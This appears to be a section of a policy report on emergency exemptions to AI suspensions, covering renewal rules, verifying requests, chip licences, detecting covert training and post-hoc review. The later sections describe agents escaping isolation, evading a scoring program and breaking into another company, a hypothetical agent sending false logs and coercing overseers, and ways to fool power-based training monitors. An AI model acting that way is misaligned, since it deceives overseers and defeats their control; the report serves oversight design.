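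### Neonicotinoids and the yearly emergency

EU pesticide law shows what can happen when an exemption has a time limit but can be granted repeatedly. In 2018 the EU banned outdoor use of three neonicotinoids, which are insecticides that harm bees. The ban covered seeds coated with them. Article 53 of the EU's pesticide regulation lets a member state authorise a pesticide for up to 120 days if a danger to crops "cannot be contained by any other reasonable means". Several governments used it to let farmers keep sowing coated seeds, especially sugar beet.

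The danger was sometimes real. In France, a virus spread by aphids cut the 2020 sugar beet harvest by roughly 30%. In 2021, the European Food Safety Authority examined 17 authorisations from eleven countries and judged them all justified, because growers lacked adequate alternatives or because aphids might become resistant to the ones they had. But aphids come back every spring, and a season fits within 120 days, so the time limit never forced anybody to stop. A reviewer who looks at one season at a time can find each exemption reasonable without asking why there is still no alternative.

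Two environmental groups and a beekeeper challenged Belgium's authorisations. On 19 January 2023, in case C-162/21, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Article 53 does not let a state authorise coated seeds that the EU has expressly banned. The ruling left Article 53 in place for other pesticides. Four days after the ruling, the French government dropped its plan to exempt sugar beet for a third year. In May, France's highest administrative court held that the 2021 and 2022 exemptions had been unlawful, but farmers had sown those seeds long before.

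The court ruled that this kind of emergency clause could not override that kind of ban, without deciding whether the aphids were an emergency. A drafter can settle this in advance by listing what an emergency exemption can never permit, such as training above the compute limit. The comparison is weaker for a hospital, which may have no warning of a suspension, whereas a farmer knows months ahead that spring is coming. By the third renewal, however, the hospital's shortage of night radiologists is just as predictable.

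### The Michigan coal plant and its 90-day orders

Section 202(c) of the US Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order power plants to run during an emergency, such as an electricity shortage. If an order conflicts with environmental law, it lasts at most 90 days and should apply only during the hours necessary, but the secretary can renew it any number of times. Some orders have been very short, such as one in Texas in 2023 that covered four hours on each of two days. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) lists 39 emergencies that led to orders between 2000 and October 2026, 23 of them from 2025 or 2026.

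The most disputed orders concern J.H. Campbell, a coal plant in Michigan. According to the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-39* (2026), the plant's owner, Consumers Energy, announced in 2021 that it would close the plant fifteen years early, and later set the closing date at 31 May 2025. On 23 May 2025, the department ordered the plant to stay available for 90 days. It has renewed the order six times. The Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) gives the latest expiry date as 12 February 2027.

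The department argues that the region is short of electricity and generating plants. T&D World's *U.S. Secretary of Energy Renews Emergency Order to Address Critical Grid Reliability* gives the department's evidence: the Campbell plant produced more than 650 megawatts every day before and during a severe winter storm in January 2026, and outages could become a hundred times more common by 2030 if reliable plants keep closing. Campbell's output shows that the plant was useful, but not that anyone would have lost power without it. The outage projection comes from a scenario in which expected shortages rise from 8 to 817 hours a year. The Congressional Research Service notes that, according to the department's own study, grid managers would not let this happen, and the figure represents growth in data centres and AI that the grid could not support.

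Critics reply that there was no emergency, because Michigan's regulators and the regional grid operator had approved the closure after checking that new sources would more than replace the plant. The grid operator does not appear to have asked for the order. *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026), an essay in The Regulatory Review, adds that the body assessing grid reliability lowered the region's risk rating from "elevated" in summer 2025 to "normal" in summer 2026. *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026) reports that Consumers Energy has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open. Environmental groups put the cost to households at over $600,000 a day.

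On 11 September 2026, a federal appeals court threw out the first order in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). The judges held that the power covers a risk of substantial harm that needs immediate action by the department rather than the states. They warned that the department's reading "invites frequent federal interventions" (quoted in Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*). The department has asked the full court to rehear the case. While that request was pending, it issued the seventh order, which Daly (2026) describes in *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay* as defying the ruling.

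The first order had expired more than a year before the judges ruled on it. The department's own *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026) also came late, answering objections to the second order two months after that order expired. Each renewal was also a new order, so the Michigan Attorney General (2026) had to file another request for reconsideration against the fifth. Short orders can be harder to challenge than one long order because each expires before anyone can rule on it. This problem would be much worse in an AI regime that issues 72-hour grants, unless a reviewer could examine a whole series of grants together.

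The department used the same power differently in October 2026. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen states and Washington, D.C., expected high demand while many power plants were closed for maintenance. It applied for an order on 11 October and received one the next day. The order let PJM call on customers' backup generators as a last resort from 13 to 16 October, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026). The announcement doesn't mention data centres, but they are among the main owners of such generators, and the department's list shows that a similar order for PJM in May named them. In an application for another such order, PJM (2026) describes switching large customers to their own generators within 15 minutes, after every other resource has run out and before it has to cut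 off anyone's power.

Unlike the Campbell orders, this one followed a request from the grid operator, lasted four days and set a condition for use. Yet PJM obtained six orders covering backup generators between May and October. Each had a different cause and an early expiry date, so none looks like an abuse. Together they suggest that PJM's region is short of power plants or lines, and more emergency orders will not fix that shortage. A data centre running on its backup generator also has no fallback left, and it may be running a hospital's AI.

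These orders compel a company to act, whereas an AI exemption permits it to, so no company will keep paying for an exemption it doesn't want. The Campbell case applies to AI most directly when the government itself wants the exemption, because the official who declared the emergency then also decides whether it continues.

### Rules for renewal

| Rule | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
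| Automatic expiry | The permission ends on its date unless somebody renews it | The same official can renew it on the same grounds |
| Rising burden of proof | Each renewal requires stronger evidence | A skilled legal team may meet the standard more easily than an overstretched hospital |
| Different approver each time | Somebody who did not make the last decision makes the next one | The newcomer knows less about the case |
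| Duty to build a fallback | Renewal depends on progress towards doing without the AI | The fallback may be late through no fault of the user |

An exemption needs at least an automatic expiry date, since without one it continues until someone ends it. The exemptions in the neonicotinoid and Campbell cases both had expiry dates but continued anyway.

The burden of proof can reasonably rise over time because evidence gets easier to collect. On the first night, a hospital may have only a doctor's signed statement. A week later, it can show its staff rota, the number of scans the model has read and the replies of the radiologists it tried to hire. Two bills in Congress would tighten section 202(c) in this way. One would allow orders that delay a plant's closure only if the grid operator asks and nothing else can meet the emergency, and would require the department to consider electricity bills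 before any extension. The other would limit the section to emergencies that exist or will occur within six months.

A different body should approve any renewal, because it has no earlier decision to defend. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft applies this rule to changes in its thresholds. The head of the proposed agency can change the thresholds at once if delay would endanger security, but the change lapses after thirty days unless a council of fifteen countries approves it. The council tries to reach consensus for 24 hours and then votes. The second approver has to decide before the renewal begins. In the Campbell case, the first independent body with power to overrule the department was the court, which acted too late.

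The duty to build a fallback addresses the cause of repeated renewals. From June 2017, the Energy Department kept two coal units in Virginia available despite limits on mercury emissions, while a utility built a power line. The orders ended in March 2019, after about 21 months. The Campbell orders will have lasted about as long when the latest one expires, but in Virginia it was clear that the orders were meant to last only until the power line was ready. Under the department's 1981 regulations, a utility already "must solve long-term problems itself", but a principle like that has little effect unless the next renewal depends on it.

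For the hospital, a drafter could combine all four rules. The duty officer grants the first 72 hours based on a signed statement and a second 72 hours based on documents. The hospital sends its third request to an independent panel, with a dated plan for hiring a night radiologist. After thirty days the emergency route closes, and the hospital needs a waiver.

### When a hard expiry would end a genuine service

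The objection to a final date is that patients may still need the service when that date arrives. Suppose the hospital has hired a radiologist who withdraws the day before the thirtieth day ends. A stroke patient who arrives on the thirty-first day would get a slower diagnosis through no fault of their own. The Virginia case supports the objection, because a legal limit of two 90-day renewals would have ended the orders about a year sooner, probably before the line was finished.

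Defenders of hard expiry can answer that the date ends only the emergency exemption. The hospital can still apply for a waiver, a month is long enough to do so, and it has known the date from the beginning. This answer works only if the waiver office has to decide before the exemption runs out. US administrative law addresses slow decisions by keeping many licences in force until the agency decides, provided the holder applied for renewal in time. A slow agency could then extend the permission indefinitely, but a cap on total compute limits the damage. At a hundred scans a night, the hospital's allowance of 10²⁰ FLOP would last a hundred nights, so the regulator can let it continue while the application is pending without giving it the means to do anything else.

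The exemption can also narrow before it ends. After the thirtieth day, it might let the hospital use the model only when the radiologist at home cannot read a scan within the hour. This would still cover the patients at greatest risk and give the managers a reason to fill the post.

If the end date can be extended, managers who expect another extension may not look very hard for a radiologist. That risk is acceptable for the hospital, since one more week of a familiar model does little harm and losing the model could leave a patient disabled. But the 1,000 rented chips should stop once they reach their computing total, even if the customer's emergency is real, because a regulator that is wrong about what the chips are doing may not be able to recover the model they produce.

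## Verifying requests and enforcing the limits

Limiting a permission to 72 hours and one scan-reading model does little good if a stranger can get the permission by posing as the hospital, or if the hospital's chips can do other work unnoticed. The duty officer must first verify who is calling. The provider must then reconnect only that hospital, and someone must check what the chips are doing.

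### Forged emergency requests to technology companies

Police in the United States normally need a subpoena, court order or warrant to obtain a customer's data from a technology company. If someone is in danger of death or serious injury, police can send an emergency data request instead, and the company may hand over the data immediately. Criminals have learned to forge these requests.

Bloomberg's *Apple and Meta Gave User Data to Hackers Who Used Forged Legal Requests* (2022) reported that both companies had given forgers customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in mid-2021. According to people familiar with the investigation, the forgers wrote from hacked police email accounts. The chat service Discord checked that a request came from a genuine police account, but a hacker was using that account.

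Companies seldom refuse emergency data requests. Apple provided data for 93% of the 1,162 it received in the second half of 2020. Most requests are probably real, and a delay may lead to someone's death. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) warned that criminals use this urgency to make companies skip their checks. Since August of that year, the bureau had seen more posts on criminal forums about forging requests and selling stolen government logins. But PayPal had rejected a forgery that included a case number and a legal code.

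Krebs on Security (2024) found a seller charging $1,000 to $3,000 for each successful forged request, with a refund for failures. It also reported figures from Kodex, a company whose portal requires police to register before requesting data from its clients. Of 1,597 emergency requests in twelve months, 485 (30%) failed a second check. Kodex has a commercial interest in this figure because it sells such checks, and a request can fail for reasons other than fraud. But if just over half of those failures were forgeries, one request in six was false, which is the rate at which letting claimants start before approval stopped being worthwhile in the earlier example.

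Registration does not stop the trade in police accounts either. In February 2026 a seller offered US police email accounts for $1,000 and access to Kodex's portal for $2,000, according to *Illicit Sale of US Police Department Accounts and Kodex Global Access* (Miller-Osborn, 2026). In September the financial company Revolut admitted sending customers' data to fraudsters who had written from a legitimate government account. Notices to affected customers listed passport copies and bank statements among the exposed data, according to *Revolut handed customer data to fraudsters using government email account* (Martin, 2026).

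### Four checks on a hospital's identity

Technology companies often first hear from a police officer during an emergency. Kodex's *Fraudulent emergency data requests* counts roughly 18,000 police jurisdictions in the United States. An AI regulator has an easier task because it only needs to know the services on its exemption list. When a hospital files its map of AI functions, it can also register the people who may request an exemption, its switchboard number and its account with the provider. Kodex checks separately whether the agency exists, whether the person works there and whether the request fits their past behaviour. The last check would flag a hospital that has only asked for scan readings and suddenly requests a general-purpose model.

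As the Discord case shows, a message from the right account does little to prove who sent it. The duty officer should therefore call back on the registered number, and never on one given in the request, which the forger may answer. According to TechSpot, one group of forgers shared recordings with WIRED of company employees phoning to confirm the group's requests.

Requiring a second approver makes it harder to get a false claim approved with one stolen account, but it can also block a genuine claim. Suppose each manager answers the phone at night four times out of five. If the rule names two managers and needs both, the hospital reaches them only 64% of the time. If any two of five managers can approve, the hospital reaches enough of them more than 99% of the time. But the larger group gives a forger more targets. If the forger has a 5% chance of taking over any one manager's account, the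 chance of controlling two rises from 0.25% with two managers to about 2.3% with five. If one approval from any of the five were enough, the forger's chance of success would be 23%.

Those figures assume that the accounts fail independently. Someone who has broken into the hospital's email system may control all five accounts, so at least one approver should confirm using a method that doesn't rely on that system, such as a physical security key.

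The officer can then issue a digital key that gives the hospital's registered account access to the named model for 72 hours. A stolen police login, by contrast, remains useful until somebody notices the theft, and the seller in February included advice on keeping accounts in use for longer. The FBI recommends expiring permissions for system administrators for a similar reason.

A forger may start with a request that looks harmless. Kodex's founder told Krebs on Security that an impostor could first ask a bank to freeze an account, then ask for the money weeks later, once staff trusted them. Similarly, a forger might send an AI regulator a routine-looking email asking it to replace the hospital's contact number. The regulator therefore needs to confirm any change to the register by calling the old number, and to wait a day before the change takes effect.

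These checks matter less when the exemption is narrow. An impostor who obtains one night of stroke readings gains almost nothing, whereas a company can't take back a home address it has given to a stalker. The officer should insist on all four checks when the request is for a general-purpose model.

### Six places to stop a running system

Suppose the officer has confirmed that the hospital is genuine. Whether the model can stay on for that hospital alone depends on where the authorities are stopping it. Perez proposes a duty to maintain the means of stopping an AI agent (a system that acts through other software) at every site where someone can halt it. There are six main sites where a model can be stopped.

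| Place | How a stop works there | Can it spare one hospital? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer withdraws a version, or retrains it to refuse some tasks | Yes, if the developer keeps a separate version for the hospital |
| Tool connections | The operator cuts the model's links to email, databases or machinery | Yes, by leaving the link to the scanners in place |
| Program server | The operator stops the program that gives the model its tasks | Yes, if the hospital has its own copy of the program |
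| Model server | The provider stops answering requests to the model | Yes, by answering only listed accounts |
| Chips | A switch or an expired licence disables the processors | Only if the hospital's work has its own chips |
| Power | The building loses its electricity | Not in a shared data centre |

An access list at the model server is usually the simplest way to exempt a hospital from a suspension, because the provider doesn't have to sort its users during the emergency, which Anthropic was unable to do in June 2026. But each hospital needs its own account. If a software supplier sends every customer's scans through a single account, the provider can't tell a stroke unit from a veterinary clinic, so the supplier has to separate its customers before the suspension.

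The access list works only while the provider controls every copy of the model. If it doesn't, the authorities may have to use cruder methods. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a paper from Brown University, arrange the responses in this order:

1. The developer or operator detects the problem.
2. They disconnect the system from the network and cancel its passwords. This fails if it has credentials nobody knows about.
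3. The developer shuts down the model. Copies may already be running elsewhere.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the facility, unless that operator is unwilling or unreachable.
5. Network companies cut the facility off.
6. The utility or grid operator cuts its power.

Exemptions get harder to preserve further down the list. Cutting the network works only if the authorities block every path, so a connection left open for a hospital could also serve the AI system being isolated. A power cut is the least precise response and may not stop the system. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. A cut could therefore leave the dangerous model running on generators while a clinic on the same circuit lost power.

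They also conclude that US officials could not cut the power both quickly and lawfully, and that a court order is the more realistic route if companies refuse to act. Cutting the power is unlikely to help if the system can move to other machines faster than anyone can find it.

The exemption should therefore state when it ends. The hospital may keep its scan reader while the provider blocks other customers, but if the authorities shut down the whole data centre, the hospital has to use its fallback. To keep the scan reader running through such a shutdown, the hospital would need to run the model on chips in its own building. The provider's access list would then no longer control the hospital's use of the model, so the regulator would need some other limit on those chips.

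### Chip licences with an emergency allowance

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one proposed limit, a licence that the chip itself checks. The licence is a cryptographic key that unlocks a set amount of computing. Once that amount is used up, the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its operator obtains another licence.

Licences can be renewed without a permanent internet connection. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes a design in which an authority signs a licence containing a computing budget and an expiry date, and the chip checks the signature and counts its own use locally. Al Ramiah and colleagues allow for renewal either digitally or through a process involving people. Whoever holds the signing key can license any use of the chips, even if they stole it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) suggests requiring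 several independent bodies to approve a chip's use, which would apply the two-approver rule to the regulator too.

An ordinary licence would leave the hospital waiting for a signature after a suspension. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) offers a partial answer: a chip whose licence has lapsed could still perform a basic set of safe actions, under what it calls a "baseline ruleset". A regulator could adapt that idea for the stroke unit as follows:

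1. Every month it signs an ordinary licence for the hospital's chips.
2. It also signs a reserve, which covers only the named scan reader and expires 72 hours after activation. The reserve has the 10¹⁹ FLOP allowance described earlier.
3. During a suspension, the ordinary licence stops working.
4. Two registered members of staff activate the reserve, and the chip records the time and their identities.
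5. The chip stops when it has used the computing allowance or reached the time limit.
6. A new reserve needs a new decision and another signature.

This gives the doctor immediate access and limits the harm from a false claim without relying on an official being awake. It also requires the regulator to decide in advance that the scan reader is safe enough for the reserve. If a defect in the scan reader itself leads to a suspension, the regulator needs a way to cancel the reserve, but an offline chip would not receive the cancellation.

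Such licences are some way off because chip-based controls lack working prototypes. Designing and manufacturing new hardware takes years, as *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* acknowledges, and replacing older chips takes longer. A regulator drafting an exemption now would have to rely mainly on account lists and controls over whole data centres.

### When the licensing link fails

A chip that stops receiving licence renewals responds the same way whether the regulator has refused to renew or the network has failed. Suppose the chip renews its licence every day and each licence lasts seven days. It can lose contact for at least six days without interrupting the hospital using it, but it will also keep running for six to seven days after the regulator refuses to renew. Allowing for longer outages always means a slower stop. The regulator could send a separate stop message, but anyone who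 wants to keep using the chip could disconnect it from the network first.

Drafters therefore have to decide which services keep running when the link fails and which stop.

| Service | When the link fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency scan reading | Keeps running within the reserve | A delay can disable a patient, and the allowance is small |
| Chemical dosing at a water plant | Hands control to staff, then stops | An abrupt stop could itself be dangerous |
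| Office chatbot | Stops | Staff can wait or work without it |
| Large training run | Saves its work and stops | A pause costs time and money |
| Model that may be escaping control | Stops at once | The system may have caused the failure |

The hospital's link is most likely to fail when doctors need the model, because a storm or cyberattack can fill the emergency department and cut the connection on the same night. The CrowdStrike outage, which disabled hospital computers, could just as easily have disabled a licensing server. A rule that stops every chip during an outage would then shut down the hospital's model even though nobody had ordered a shutdown.

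The reserve also reduces what an operator can gain by faking an outage. A hospital that unplugs its network cable gets only 10¹⁹ FLOP for reading scans, provided the chip can't reset its own count. A comparable allowance makes no sense for a training cluster, because the operator could disconnect it to finish a forbidden model.

### Checking that exempt chips only run inference

A large service, such as the national ambulance system described earlier, has to prove that its chips run only inference. Researchers are testing whether an outsider can check this without reading the operator's code or patients' data.

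Training leaves physical signs, such as a brief change in a chip's power draw when it updates the model's weights after processing a batch of examples. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) looked for training in nine built-in readings, including power and temperature. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) instead used a separate probe around a chip's power cable, so that the operator could not falsify the readings in software. Both studies trained a program on examples of training and other work.

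Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe for a simpler task, checking whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared. Kimpson trained a program only on recordings of permitted work, and it raised an alarm at anything else. This approach suits an exemption that names one model and one function, because the inspector has only a few kinds of work to record.

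| Study | Results on ordinary work | Results on disguised training | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% correctly classified; 3.06% of other work wrongly flagged as training | 43–87% on the hardest cases | Nine types of Nvidia chip |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% correctly classified | At least 99% for three disguises; 48–88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule | One Nvidia H200 |
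| Kimpson | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% of five-second windows | One Nvidia H200, running a small model |

Kimpson's monitor also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds. But the results are not directly comparable, because Kimpson didn't test the disguise that had worked best against the other two. The false-alarm figure is also less certain than it looks, because the chip was idle for almost all of the 8.8 hours and ran inference for less than half an hour. The monitor raised no alarms while the chip ran inference, but a test that short can't rule out a true rate of about six an hour.

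Even a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms when cheating is rare. Suppose a regulator runs Rahman and Tajdari's classifier once at each of 1,000 exempt sites, five of which are secretly training. If those five made no effort to hide it, the classifier would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 30 innocent sites, so roughly six in seven alarms would be false. If the five used the disguise that is hardest to detect, it might catch only two. When a hospital triggers an alarm, the regulator should therefore send an inspector rather than automatically switch off the hospital's scan reader.

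Kimpson's method depends on an honest reference recording. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording permitted work, the monitor may learn to treat training as normal and raise no alarm, so nobody notices the failure. Inspectors have to control the recording and later run known training to see whether the alarm sounds, although a monitor that passes this test can still miss training that is better disguised. They also need recordings from several days, because in a rough check, a monitor using a reference from a single day flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days.

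*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) shows mathematically that different workloads can produce the same power trace, so a meter can at best set an upper bound on hidden computing. Kimpson, a co-author, notes that the bound becomes much tighter if the inspector can rerun the declared work and compare the results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by the same group, simulated the power use of whole data centres. Its detector needed at least two readings a second and gave about three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without training, but it also reacted to some workloads that resemble training.

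Nobody has yet shown that these methods work on a real data centre running many models for many customers. Kimpson's disguises also did not adapt to the monitor, as a determined company's would. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) predicts that well-funded operators will fool many simple measurements, for example by accepting 20% slower training. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28% to 69%, which a company might accept in order to train a forbidden model.

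Physical limits are harder to get around than a classifier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* also describes restricting fast communication to small groups of chips, perhaps 128, which is far more than a hospital needs. These groups could still run inference but could not easily join a large training run. Another option is hardware that can't train models efficiently, which Barnett and colleagues place in the middle of their three grades for readiness.

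The distinction between training and inference may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may come to look more alike, and that models can gain ability by using more computing at inference. A cap on total computing would still work, because it doesn't depend on telling the two apart. An exempt service should therefore have both the cap and the monitor.

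### When the AI system gains from the exemption

A suspended agent that reads email, writes reports and operates other software could influence the decision about whether to use it, unlike a scan reader that only reports "stroke suspected". It might do so because its developer trained it to keep a service running regardless of the consequences, or because it acquired aims that nobody intended.

Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that breaks into several hundred organisations, including hospitals, while sending its operator false logs for weeks. They warn that such a system could also persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise stop it. In at least one real incident, a developer did not know what its agents were doing. In July 2026, as Perez recounts, about 1,200 OpenAI agents under test found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them.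 They reached the open internet and tried to evade the program scoring them, and 700 of them broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Its security team stopped the intrusion without knowing the source, and OpenAI needed four more days to trace it to its own agents. The agents were not seeking an exemption, but an official who had asked OpenAI for its logs during those four days might have been falsely reassured.

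Approval should therefore rest on evidence that the AI system could not have written or changed.

| What the officer needs to know | Evidence the system might control | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a patient? | An electronic record that the system can edit | The treating doctor, reached through the registered switchboard |
| Is a radiologist available? | A rota that the system maintains | The radiologist, reached by phone |
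| Has the fallback failed? | A report that the system wrote | Staff who tried the fallback themselves |
| Is the model doing only permitted work? | Logs on the same server | A meter that the regulator owns and the system can't reach |

Human confirmation isn't enough if the human is only repeating the agent's output. A manager who has read a convincing report from the agent may sincerely tell the duty officer that the fallback is unsafe. The officer should ask what the manager has seen or tested without the agent's help. The regulator should also avoid using the suspended model, or a close relative of it, to sort or summarise the requests.

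If the regulator suspects a model of deceiving its operators, it should not reconnect the model to gather evidence about whether the exemption is justified. Even a brief reconnection could let the model alter records or contact the staff deciding its case. The hospital should use its fallback while investigators examine an isolated copy.

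## Reviewing each use and penalising misuse

A meter can confirm that a hospital's chips ran only a scan reader for 72 hours, but not that the hospital had an emergency, so someone has to review that afterwards. Where a service may start before anyone approves it, this review is also the main deterrent to false claims. Two government programmes show what happens when the review is missing or weak.

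### The FBI's exigent letters

After the 11 September 2001 attacks, a phone company placed an analyst in the FBI's New York office to supply call records linked to the hijackers. At first the FBI obtained a grand jury subpoena before each request. From November 2002, agents sometimes sent an "exigent letter" instead, citing urgent circumstances and promising a subpoena later. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of Exigent Letters* (2010), the New York office later served the promised subpoenas.

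In 2003 the practice spread to a new unit at FBI headquarters, where employees of three phone companies worked alongside the agents. By November 2006 the unit had sent at least 722 letters, covering more than 2,000 phone numbers. The inspectors found 798 letters across the whole FBI and believed there were more. In nearly all the unit's letters, agents told the company that subpoenas were already with federal prosecutors. The inspector general told Congress that in most cases nobody had asked for a subpoena, and that many letters involved no emergency (Fine 2010, *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice*).

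Exigent letters were popular because they were easy to issue. The lawful route in a terrorism case was a national security letter, which an agent could send only after four approvals, the last from a senior official. An exigent letter needed one signature and no review by a supervisor or lawyer. Phone company employees sometimes drafted the letters, and one made a desktop shortcut for producing them. One senior official compared the arrangement to "having the ATM in your living room". FBI staff also asked for records by email, by phone and on sticky notes.

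The promised subpoenas did not follow because nobody was responsible for checking that they did. Some agents told Fine that they thought somebody else had approved the letters. Others said that follow-up was not their responsibility. The unit started a tracking system but abandoned it. FBI lawyers learned of the letters in late 2004 but let their use continue. In 2006, officials signed 11 "blanket" national security letters to cover earlier requests, although the law did not allow retroactive authorisation.

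An outside review ended the practice. Congress had ordered the inspector general to examine national security letters, and the March 2007 report exposed the exigent letters. The FBI then banned them, trained its staff and moved the phone companies' employees out of its offices. The unit had already cut back from 323 letters in 2004 to 35 in 2006, possibly in part because the inspectors had begun asking about them by then.

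The FBI had kept no copies, so the inspectors had to subpoena the letters from the phone companies. The bureau then reviewed the 2,222 numbers that appeared only in exigent letters:

| What the FBI found or did | Share of numbers |
|---|---|
| Found a subpoena or other legal process, issued before or after the request | 39% |
| Issued a new national security letter because an investigation was still open | 34% |
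| Judged that the request had met the legal test for an emergency | 3% |
| Decided to delete the records | 18% |
| Found no records in its databases | 6% |

The 3% probably understates the number of real emergencies, because the reviewers considered that ground only after the others had failed. The FBI maintained that a substantial number of requests had qualified, but nobody can now check this because the agents did not record what the emergency was. The lack of records protected agents who had invented an emergency and prevented the others from proving that theirs was real.

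An AI provider would have much the same conflict of interest as the phone companies, which had contracts to serve the FBI. It earns money by keeping a hospital connected, so it should not be the only check on the hospital's claim of an emergency. But a hospital has less power over its regulator than the FBI had over the phone companies, and the regulator can refuse the hospital's next request if the paperwork for the last one never arrived.

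### San Francisco's emergency reports

San Francisco requires a report after each emergency use. Since 2019, city departments have generally needed the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, to approve a policy before they use surveillance technology. Section 19B.7 of the San Francisco Administrative Code lets them skip this step in an emergency. They must stop using the technology when the emergency ends or after seven days, whichever comes first. They may keep only relevant data, and must report to the Board within 60 days of the start of the emergency. Because the deadline runs from the start, a department cannot delay its report by claiming that the emergency is continuing.

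Three of the reports filed under this rule concern borrowed equipment. The San Francisco Police Department's *SF Administrative Code 19B.7, Written Exigency Report* (2024), dated 22 January, describes a search for firearms in October 2023 in which a neighbouring force flew a drone. The operation was dangerous but foreseen, since the police had obtained a warrant and assessed the risks in advance. They were unsure whether the rule covered another force's drone, and reported it "out of an abundance of caution".

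The San Francisco Police Department's next report, dated 5 February, describes a 25-minute drone flight over a house where a robbery suspect had barricaded the doors. The police kept footage and gave it to prosecutors. The rule allows disclosure to a third party only if a court authorises it or the law requires it, and the police cited neither a court authorisation nor a legal requirement.

The San Francisco Police Department's *Exigency Report to Board of Supervisors Re. Cellular Communications Interception Technology* (2026) concerns a threat of violence on New Year's Eve 2025. Police in San Jose used a cell-site simulator, a device that imitates a phone mast, to help find a suspect. The report describes the use as "limited in duration" but gives no start or end time and doesn't mention whether police kept any data.

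The police dated these three letters 96, 84 and 90 calendar days after the events. Yet *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025), from the San Francisco Controller's Office, examined six emergency reports and found only two past the 60-day deadline, by 8 and 45 days. The auditors may have counted just weekdays, which would put the October letter at 68 days and the November letter at exactly 60. The rule does not specify which kind of day it means. Drafters can avoid this ambiguity by setting deadlines in hours or calendar days.

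The auditors' more serious finding was that no office tracks emergency uses or checks that reports arrive. Departments don't have to publish the reports, and only the police had posted any. The auditors did not establish whether other departments had used the emergency clause. People harmed by a violation can complain only if they learn of it, and can sue if the city doesn't correct it within 30 days of their complaint.

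The police also need the emergency clause less than they once did. Voters changed the law in March 2024, and under the San Francisco Administrative Code the police can now use a new surveillance technology for a year before submitting a policy, then continue unless the Board rejects it. Careful reporting on an emergency exemption achieves little if the same user can rely on a broader permission that doesn't require an emergency.

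### What each use should leave behind

Both cases suggest that an AI user should record facts that a reviewer can compare with somebody else's records. A menu choice such as "urgent" can't be checked in this way. Only 77 of the 722 letters from FBI headquarters gave a date range, and the FBI later found that it had collected records outside the permitted period for 302 numbers.

| Entry | Hospital at night | How the reviewer checks it |
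|---|---|---|
| Claimant | The treating doctor and the second approver | Staff rota; a call through the registered switchboard |
| Danger | Suspected stroke at 02:10; radiologist an hour away | Arrival record; a call to the radiologist |
| Model | Scan reader, version 4.2, unmodified | Provider's log |
| Computing used | 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for three scans | Chip's counter or provider's bill |
| Outputs kept | Three readings, in the patients' records only | Inspection of the machines' storage |
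| End time | 06:55, when the day radiologist arrived | Time of the last request to the model |

The hospital should keep the patients' names, the provider should keep its log of requests, and the regulator should keep the permission and a case number. This way no single party can lose or delete the whole record, and the regulator doesn't accumulate medical data. The hospital could file its part within 24 hours of the exemption ending, since software can fill in most of it. A reviewer who had no part in granting the exemption would decide the case within 30 days, or before any third grant begins if that is sooner. If the exemption lasts longer than a week, the hospital should file an interim record.

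The consequences should depend on what the reviewer finds.

| Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The doctor was honestly mistaken about the danger | No penalty; clearer instructions if others could make the same mistake |
| The record is late or incomplete | A correction order, then a fine on the organisation if it happens again |
| The hospital used the model for billing | Repayment of the gain, a fine, and a review of all its earlier uses |
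| Somebody invented an emergency or altered the log | A larger fine, and personal penalties for those responsible |
| Somebody trained a model | The same penalties, plus surrender of the model and deletion of other copies |

Barring a hospital from further exemptions because its managers lied would mainly harm its next stroke patient. The regulator can instead transfer those managers' approval rights to someone else, such as a doctor at another hospital.

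### How a tamper-evident log works

Someone who has misused an exemption may try to edit the record before the review. A tamper-evident log cannot prevent this, but it makes the change visible. The log uses a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint, often 64 characters long. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different fingerprint, and no one knows a practical way to find another text with the same fingerprint.

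1. At 02:14 the machine logs that two members of staff activated the exemption, and calculates the entry's fingerprint.
2. At 02:16 it logs the first scan. This entry includes the previous fingerprint, so its own fingerprint depends on both entries.
3. Each later entry continues the chain in the same way.
4. Every few minutes, the machine sends the latest fingerprint to the regulator.

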